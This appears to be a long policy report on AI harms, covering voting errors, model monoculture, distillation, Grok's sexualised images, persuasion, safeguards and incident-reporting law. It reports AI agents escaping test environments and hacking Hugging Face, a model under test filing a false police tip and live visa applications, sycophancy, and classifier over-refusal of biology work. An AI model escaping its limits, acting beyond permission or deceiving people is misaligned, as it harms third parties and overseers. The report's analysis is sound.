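Some users also report benefits. In a Mental Health UK poll of 2,000 adults, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of these users, 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. The difference between the reported benefits and harms does not measure lives saved, because people cannot easily judge what would have happened to them without the chatbot, and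 the poll could not include anyone who had died.

Moore and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a randomised trial. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a generative AI therapy chatbot had significantly fewer symptoms than people on a waiting list. This comparison is undemanding but realistic in England, where the British Medical Association estimated that 1.7 million people were waiting for mental health care in 2025. The trial tested a therapy product, so its result may not apply to a general assistant that people use for homework as well as when they are in despair.

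Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with researchers, along with borderline cases that led to no harm. Researchers could then compare people who wrote similar messages but received different replies. The comparison would be imperfect because a chatbot's reply depends on everything the user has already written. A developer could learn more by first giving a new safeguard to a random group of users, then comparing how often those users and others later showed signs of crisis.

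## How individual harms grow into harms to a whole society

Chatbots have so many users that even a rare failure can hurt a lot of people. A flaw in one model can also reach many organisations at once because they all rely on it, and a model's abilities can spread to systems with weaker safeguards. Fakes can become so numerous that investigators cannot keep up and people stop believing real evidence.

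### Wrong answers about voting

If a billion people each asked a chatbot one question a week, an error rate of 0.1% would produce a million wrong answers a week. On some subjects the rate is far higher. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions based on common Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of a sample of October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

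Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The companies replied to NPR for McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the Claude website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

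Bot Mutiny cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users, or roughly 57 million people, searched for information with them. If one in ten of them asked a single question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 330,000 people would have received such an answer. The real number could be much lower or higher, since nobody has published how many people asked.

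Other tests found higher error rates, partly because they counted different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 29% of answers incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but only 12% likely to mislead someone in a way that could affect their ability to vote. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In Scotland, the think tank Demos found misinformation in answers to 34% of its questions, including false claims that voters needed identification at polling stations, according to the newsletter Anchor Change.

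Even hundreds of thousands of misleading answers might not change who wins an election. Mistakes that affect both parties' supporters equally would mostly cancel out, although each person who misses a deadline still loses a vote. Failures are more likely to change the result if they mainly affect one group. Gardner reported that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

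The effect of chatbots also depends on what voters would have read instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than those results. A chatbot may therefore be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have clicked on a dubious link, but probably not for someone who would have gone to the official election website.

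### Many services, one model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had introduced the same flaw at about the same time for people who had only the product in common. Withdrawing it removed the flaw for all of them, so relying on one supplier can spread repairs as well as faults.

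Researchers call widespread reliance on the same model "algorithmic monoculture", after farmland planted with a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements. A bank that wrongly turns down a good borrower does limited damage if the next bank judges the borrower independently, but if both use the same model, the second bank will probably turn the borrower down too.

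A shared model is one of the common causes described earlier, and its effect is measurable. For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model, which made ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, adding more copies could never raise the figure above about 1.5, the reciprocal of the correlation. The test used only 50 questions, but the result is a useful warning to anyone who plans to have several copies of a model check one another's work.

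Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but if the pattern has continued, the leading models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

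Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models. This is a good objection to the one-third baseline. Suppose one wrong answer is tempting, so that 70% of independent mistakes land on it and 15% on each of the other two. Two unrelated models would then agree on 53.5% of their shared mistakes (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²), which is not far from 60%. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect tricky questions and not a shared defect, but the same mistake could still affect someone twice.

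Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which all employers use the same job description and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If all employers used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). When each of the 20 picked a model at random from a varied set, about 20% still got none.

Not all of that 20% is harm, since some applicants may have been such a poor fit for the job that any sensible employer would have rejected them. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which monoculture benefits applicants on average, because those who receive several offers can choose among them. But even if applicants gain on average, every employer can still reject the same group of people for the same bad reason.

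### Abilities that spread without their safeguards

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a standard way to make a smaller, cheaper model. A company can also use it to copy a competitor's work without permission. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed covert distillation campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages assume that each campaign ran throughout the period listed.

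| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

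A campaign like this copies Claude's abilities but not the classifiers and account monitoring that Anthropic runs around it. Anthropic also says its own research found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. That is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The number of exchanges also does not measure how dangerous the resulting model is, and the developer of that model may add new safeguards.

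The campaigns also caused privacy problems. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Some requests contained confidential company documents, and one set exposed working login details for a Russian government database. The distillers also used stolen access keys, so stealing keys can help a lab copy a model as well as help criminals break into more companies.

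Strong safeguards on one model may lead a distiller to target another. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

Copied abilities become much harder to contain once somebody publishes a model's weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Even if it had refused some, users could have trained the refusals away.

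Defenders have as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry and Lee estimated that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has since widened. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka put the gap on general benchmarks at 93 days on 3 December.

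When the most advanced models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind closed ones, people could download models with the cyber abilities of September 2026's closed models by about March or April 2027. However, the AI Security Institute warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

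Open-weight models can already do serious damage in tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. But open weights also let a hospital run a model without sending patient data to an outside company, and let safety researchers examine the model in ways a closed one does not allow.

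### A flood of sexualised images

In late December 2025, the social network X let people use Grok to edit any picture posted there. Many users asked it to undress people, mostly women, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

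The New York Times gave a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, so they do not contradict each other. In a sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, the campaign group found 101 that appeared to sexualise children. It estimated a total of 23,000 such images, but from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. A bigger limitation is that the group did not examine users' prompts, so it could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent.

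Users who requested such images of real people without their consent were responsible for that misuse. But the volume also depended on X's decision to put the tool beside everyone's photographs and publish its output. According to the Times, Grok posted just over 300,000 images of all kinds in the nine days before the surge and 4.4 million in the next nine. Publicity from Musk's posts explains part of the increase. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January, and within a week it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

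NIST warns in its generative AI profile that sexual abuse images of children who do not exist can still harm real children, because they can divert time and resources from finding victims. The effect can be abrupt. Suppose a police unit can examine 1,000 images a day and receives 800, all of them real. If another 400 fakes arrive each day, the backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 73,000 within a year, and a real child in one of those images may wait months for help, even though two-thirds of the incoming images are still real.

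Convincing fakes can also help guilty people, who can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once the public knows that such fakes exist. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested the idea on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a report of a scandal misinformation regained some support when the report was in writing, but the claim largely failed against video. It did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

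The experiments are good evidence that individual liars can benefit, but they do not support the larger fear that people will stop believing anything. But they took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so the advantage of video evidence may have shrunk.

### Covert persuasion

A chatbot that slightly shifted the opinions of everyone who used it could change a country's politics without telling an obvious lie. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it, so its advantage seems to come largely from supplying more information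 faster.

But these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions: a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

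Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points. One likely reason for the gap is that people seldom raise economic policy while asking for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet, so the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

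Their experiment is the best evidence against equating persuasive ability with political influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks influence will be harder to achieve than laboratory results suggest. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than the experiment because successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice.

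A shift of 1 point could still matter in a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users in the same direction. Among 100 million people, that would change a million answers. The experimental chatbot instead argued against whatever each person already believed, so in a divided country its effects would partly cancel out. Someone trying to tilt an election would have to push everyone the same way for months without an employee or outside researcher noticing. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may be easier to sway on a candidate they know little about.

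### When many small harms become societal

The number of people affected is a poor test of societal harm by itself, because nearly any flaw in a product with a billion users will affect many of them. If slightly wrong recipes spoiled a million dinners, few people would call that a harm to society.

Individual harms can together have an effect that they would not have separately. If chatbots cause 500 people across the United States to miss a voter registration deadline, those people lose a vote. If all 500 live in a congressional district that a candidate wins by 400 votes, the errors could change who represents about 760,000 residents, most of whom never asked a chatbot anything. Similarly, 20 mistaken rejections are a nuisance when they are spread across 20 applicants who each find another job, but if one applicant receives all 20, they can shut that person out of work entirely.

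The Grok images count as a harm to society by their number alone, and the harm extends further if women who never appeared in one stop posting photographs of themselves. The case is weaker for the voting errors, because the tests counted wrong answers, not missed votes. They show that a great many people could have been misled, but not that any election was harmed. Putting a more capable model in more hands does not in itself injure anyone, but distillation and open weights have made a large harm more likely, which is a good reason for precautions.

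Small harms are also easy to miss while they accumulate. Someone who arrives at a polling station a day late may blame their own memory. A rejected job applicant rarely learns which model the employer used, let alone that 19 other employers used a similar one.

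## Safeguards, reporting duties and the risks they create

Companies and governments can interrupt a cascade before training begins, when a user makes a request, when the developer reviews an account, when a laboratory orders materials, or after an attack has started. Early measures leave the most time, but they affect every user, nearly all of whom are harmless. Later measures can target a few suspects but may come too late.

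### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

One safeguard is to filter hazardous material out of a model's training data so that the model cannot supply it from memory. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. The protection also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, lasting more than ten times as long as safeguards added in post-training.

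Filtering training data is one of the few safeguards that an open-weight model keeps after release. It is weaker in a product with web access, where the model can search for the missing information. The models tested were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. Filtering heavily enough to prevent that could leave the model of little use to virologists.

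### Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

In early 2025, Anthropic reported testing its classifiers against 10,000 machine-written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased computing use by about 24% and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations. A version the company described in January 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed much less computing power.

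Even a 4.4% success rate matters if people keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, at least one of 16 would probably succeed. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated tries can still get through. Developers therefore also monitor accounts, where a long run of blocked requests is easy to notice.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company combined such measures for Claude Opus 4.6. Classifiers checked conversations in real time, and outside testers could earn rewards for finding weaknesses. Staff fixed the weaknesses they learned about and searched for widely available ways to defeat the safeguards. They also vetted users who wanted exemptions from the classifiers and protected the model's weights from theft. Claude Sonnet 4, which knew noticeably less biology and chemistry, had less extensive protection.

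With these measures in place, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For new kinds of weapons, its summary listed only one current measure, continued monitoring of the model's capabilities, and it rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic was judging its own products, and it made these ratings before it released its later, stronger models. The weaker protection against new weapons is also consistent with the biological cases in its September report, where the classifiers let through most of the work on new toxins.

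The *Risk Report* usefully distinguishes between the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers' models already pose and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. One refusal may achieve little if another company's model will answer the same question, but if every company reasoned that way, no model would refuse.

Monitoring an account can reveal misuse that is not apparent from a single request. Anthropic found that the espionage group that targeted hotel guests had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. A victim relying on those products might have noticed nothing, while the AI developer could observe the work in progress. Nobody knows what share of malicious users such monitoring catches, because those it misses are not counted.

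### DNA orders and public-health response

Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from a model still needs materials. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks apply wherever the buyer got the idea, so they can also catch a skilled scientist whose questions looked legitimate to a chatbot.

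Members of the industry's main screening consortium have said they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, so coverage is wide but incomplete. Screening software also needs updating as AI improves. A Microsoft-led team (Wittmann and colleagues) reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening tools had missed some harmful proteins redesigned by AI. After their makers updated them, the tools flagged about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so the test does not show how many would have been dangerous.

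DNA screening does not protect against chemical poisons, cyberattacks or bad advice to a suicidal person. For those threats, an alert bank, a doctor or the police may have the last chance to prevent harm. In the Gujarat case, for example, police arrested the suspect, a doctor, before any attack.

After a biological attack, the speed of the public-health response matters most if the disease spreads between people. If cases double every four days, a warning eight days earlier lets doctors begin responding when there are a quarter as many cases. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and preventive antibiotics work against it. When somebody mailed anthrax to American media offices and senators in 2001, 22 people fell ill, five of whom died, and health officials gave antibiotics to thousands who might have breathed it in. Better surveillance and stocks of medicine would help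 just as much in a natural outbreak, so they are worth paying for even if AI adds little to the risk.

### Advanced biology for trusted users only

Anthropic wants only approved users to have access to the most capable biological tools. Its five research cases illustrated that the text of a request often does not show whether the work is for a vaccine or a weapon, but that facts about the person and the institution sometimes do.

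Approval could also help legitimate researchers. An extra refusal rate of 0.38% is an average across all conversations, and the refusals do not fall evenly. If 1% of conversations concerned biology and accounted for all the extra refusals, biologists would have 38% of their conversations refused. At the newer rate of 0.05%, the share would be 5%. Exempting a vetted vaccine laboratory would remove that burden without weakening the classifier for everyone else.

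Requiring proof of legitimacy before granting access could be unfair. A large American university can easily prove that it is a serious institution, but a clinic in a poor country may have no compliance office and may be in a region the company does not serve, even though it could be the first to encounter a new disease. Academics outside large institutions and people starting small companies would face similar difficulties.

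Private control is a deeper problem. If the best models become essential to biology, their developers will decide who can do leading research, perhaps without giving reasons or hearing appeals. A developer that also worked on medicines would decide which of its competitors could use its models. Commercial interests could also lead a developer to approve a valuable customer whose work deserved closer scrutiny.

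An independent body could do the vetting instead. Wittmann and colleagues let the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, decide who may see the sensitive data from their DNA screening study. Governments could also do the vetting, and the United States already runs security checks on people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. But a government could favour its own military programmes, and Anthropic's first case involved work planned for a military research institute.

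Even good vetting will miss some dangerous insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist whose work gave him a legitimate reason to handle the bacterium. He died before any trial, and some scientists dispute parts of the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker had credentials that would probably have qualified him for access to a restricted AI model. Developers would still have to monitor trusted users, whose accounts are also especially attractive to thieves.

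Restricting access to the most dangerous abilities seems better than giving them to everyone or denying them to all researchers. But the case for restricting a few abilities is much stronger than for restricting biology in general, and the restrictions would be easier to accept if someone outside the company heard appeals.

### Protections that create new risks

To monitor for weapons requests, software has to read conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. The company does not always have to keep these conversations, since a classifier can check a message and then discard it. But the company can detect a pattern that develops over several weeks only if it has kept some record of the earlier messages.

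Stored conversations are a target for thieves. If a company keeps them for two years instead of 30 days, a thief who steals them all gets about 24 times as many. Keeping only flagged conversations reduces the number, but a higher share of them will be compromising, such as a novelist's questions about poison or a patient's violent thoughts. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy terms allowed it to keep rule-breaking conversations for up to two years.

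Litigants, as well as thieves, may want the records. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order covered new conversations for several months. Although it was unrelated to safety, it shows that a company cannot always keep its promises to delete data.

Vetting users creates sensitive data too. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said attackers might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had supplied them to prove their age. The breach happened at an outside company that handled customer support. A list of scientists approved for advanced biological work would probably be much shorter but might be more useful to a foreign intelligence service.

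A developer can reduce some of these risks by storing less data, encrypting what it stores, limiting which employees can read it and deleting it on a schedule. It can also confirm that an institution has checked someone's identity without keeping a copy of the passport. The risks created by a ban are harder to reduce. A ban stops a user from getting more help, but the developer can no longer see what that person does next, and the user may move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

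Privacy measures can also weaken safety. A developer that deletes every conversation immediately may be unable to investigate a death or warn other companies about an attacker. If a hospital runs an open-weight model to keep patient records on site, no outside company can detect an employee who misuses the model. The hospital must then monitor use itself, which is a reasonable trade-off if it has the staff.

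### When a company should report a user

A report to the police can prevent an attack, but it can also bring officers to the home of someone who was writing a thriller. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the harm an attack would do, q the chance that a report would prevent it, and C the harm of reporting an innocent person. Reporting does more good than harm on average if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

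Suppose that an attack would be 1,000 times as bad as a false report, and that a report has a one in ten chance of preventing it. Reporting then makes sense if the threat has more than about a 1% chance of being real. But among people just above that threshold, about 99 in 100 would be innocent. If companies sent the police thousands of such reports, officers could give little time to each. If this lack of time cut the chance of preventing an attack to one in a hundred, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

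False reports can do lasting damage. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google's software had flagged photographs a father had taken, at a nurse's request, of his young son's medical condition. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, so Google had little choice but to report the photographs once its reviewers thought they showed abuse.

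No such general duty covers threats that a user reveals to a chatbot. Psychotherapists are a closer comparison. In its *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. However, a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask questions, while an AI company may have only a transcript and an email address.

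The companies' own policies differ mainly in how precise they are. In August 2025, OpenAI said that trained reviewers examined conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that it might refer a case to the police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time it did not refer cases of self-harm, citing privacy. It later said it would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and the danger was imminent. In its September report, Anthropic says only that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". This wording allows for judgement, but an outsider could not use it to tell whether the company had made a mistake.

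Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI banned the shooter's account but did not tell the police, because it decided that the conversations did not show a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, the company told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now refer the same account to the police. That is an admission that the old threshold for reporting was too high, though nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack if they had been told.

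"Imminent" is a particularly poor test for biological weapons because somebody might prepare one for months, and a company that waited for an imminent attack would probably report far too late. A better test is whether the user has a specific harmful aim and has begun to act on it, for instance by naming a target or trying to obtain materials. By that standard, OpenAI should not have reported all the hundreds of users who asked about poisons and biological weapons, but it should have reported anyone who named an intended victim.

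The case for reporting suicidal users to the police is weaker. Officers are often not the best people to help, and users who fear a police visit may stop confiding in anyone. A crisis line or a contact the user has chosen in advance will usually be a better first step, unless the person is about to die.

Whatever the threshold, a person should make the final decision. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company did not detect this until late September, and the police learned that the tip was false in early October. Companies could also publish how many users they report and how many cases turn out to be real. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate p or q.

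### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Company policy still mostly governs reports about a user's intentions, but several laws now cover failures of the AI system itself. The European Union's are the broadest. Its AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its likely harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

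The developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
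- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters a great deal for a cascade because it allows for steps between the AI system's failure and the final harm.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Privacy is not among them, though signatories must also look for other risks to fundamental rights. The Code gives signatories 2 days to file a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but remains bound by the Act.

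In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The paper points out that OpenAI may not have had to report the hack at all, since it arguably caused none of the four harms listed in the rules. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

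### California and New York

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken into somebody else's system, as Fischer and Presta explain. The main duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

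The definition is much narrower than the EU's. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control only if they kill or injure someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Finally, it covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which generally means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

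To count as catastrophic, a harm must be large enough and must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital that killed 60 people might therefore not count if a criminal had directed the AI at every step.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027, so it did not yet require reports in December 2026. According to Fischer and Presta, its definition is essentially the same as California's, but its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. Reports will go to the state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same deadline and starting date. Fischer and Presta judge that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its test has clearly met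 the states' definition.

A narrow definition has some advantages. An emergency office that received every chatbot error could overlook the one report that mattered, and a small developer could spend more time on paperwork than on repairs. But most cascades become catastrophic only at the end, if at all, so a law that requires reports only after mass casualties will give regulators little information about the steps that lead to them.

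### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
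2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

This resembles how banks control financial risk, and it could catch failures that a safety team has an incentive to play down. But the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord's text leaves open the possibility of laws later.

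The companies agreed in December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Because the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, a company could keep every December promise without a completed audit.

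The four layers send information to the board, not to the government. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, the leaders of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, separately demanded outside reporting. They said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply.

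The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to defeat a model's safeguards). The task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The demand for disclosure is best seen as strong political pressure, which may work on companies that want the administration's goodwill.

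### A leak that ends in an attack

Suppose a fault in a leading developer's chatbot reveals a hospital technician's login details to a stranger. A criminal uses them to shut down the hospital's computers, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late. The developer would have different duties under each set of rules.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | After the leak | After the death |
|---|---|---|---|
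| EU AI Act and Code | The model's developer, to the AI Office | Arguable, if the leak breached duties protecting fundamental rights | Yes, if the chatbot's failure led to the death, even indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | No | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The model's developer, to the state | No | Probably not |
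| White House Accord | The company's own teams and auditor, to its board | No duty to tell the government | No duty, though the task force expects immediate disclosure |

The state laws would require a report if the criminal had used the login to steal the model's weights and somebody had died as a result. They would also require one if the leak had led to a biological attack with more than 50 casualties and the model had given expert-level help. In both cases the later event would trigger the duty, and the leak would matter only as part of the explanation.

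Ordinary privacy law fills some of the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for personal data must generally report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Every US state also requires companies to notify people about certain breaches, though the kinds of data covered vary. These duties would probably produce the earliest report, but it would describe a data leak rather than an attack.

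The AI developer may also not know that anybody died. The hospital would know about the shutdown, and the police might eventually find out where the criminal got the login. If a smaller company built the faulty chatbot on the developer's model, that company could be the only one aware of the leak, and none of the AI rules in the table would clearly require it to report. Regulators could learn more by sharing breach reports with one another than by adding another reporting deadline for the developer.

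### Near misses and candid reports

New voluntary federal guidance goes further than the state laws in one respect. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published recommended practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The agencies also want reports of near misses.

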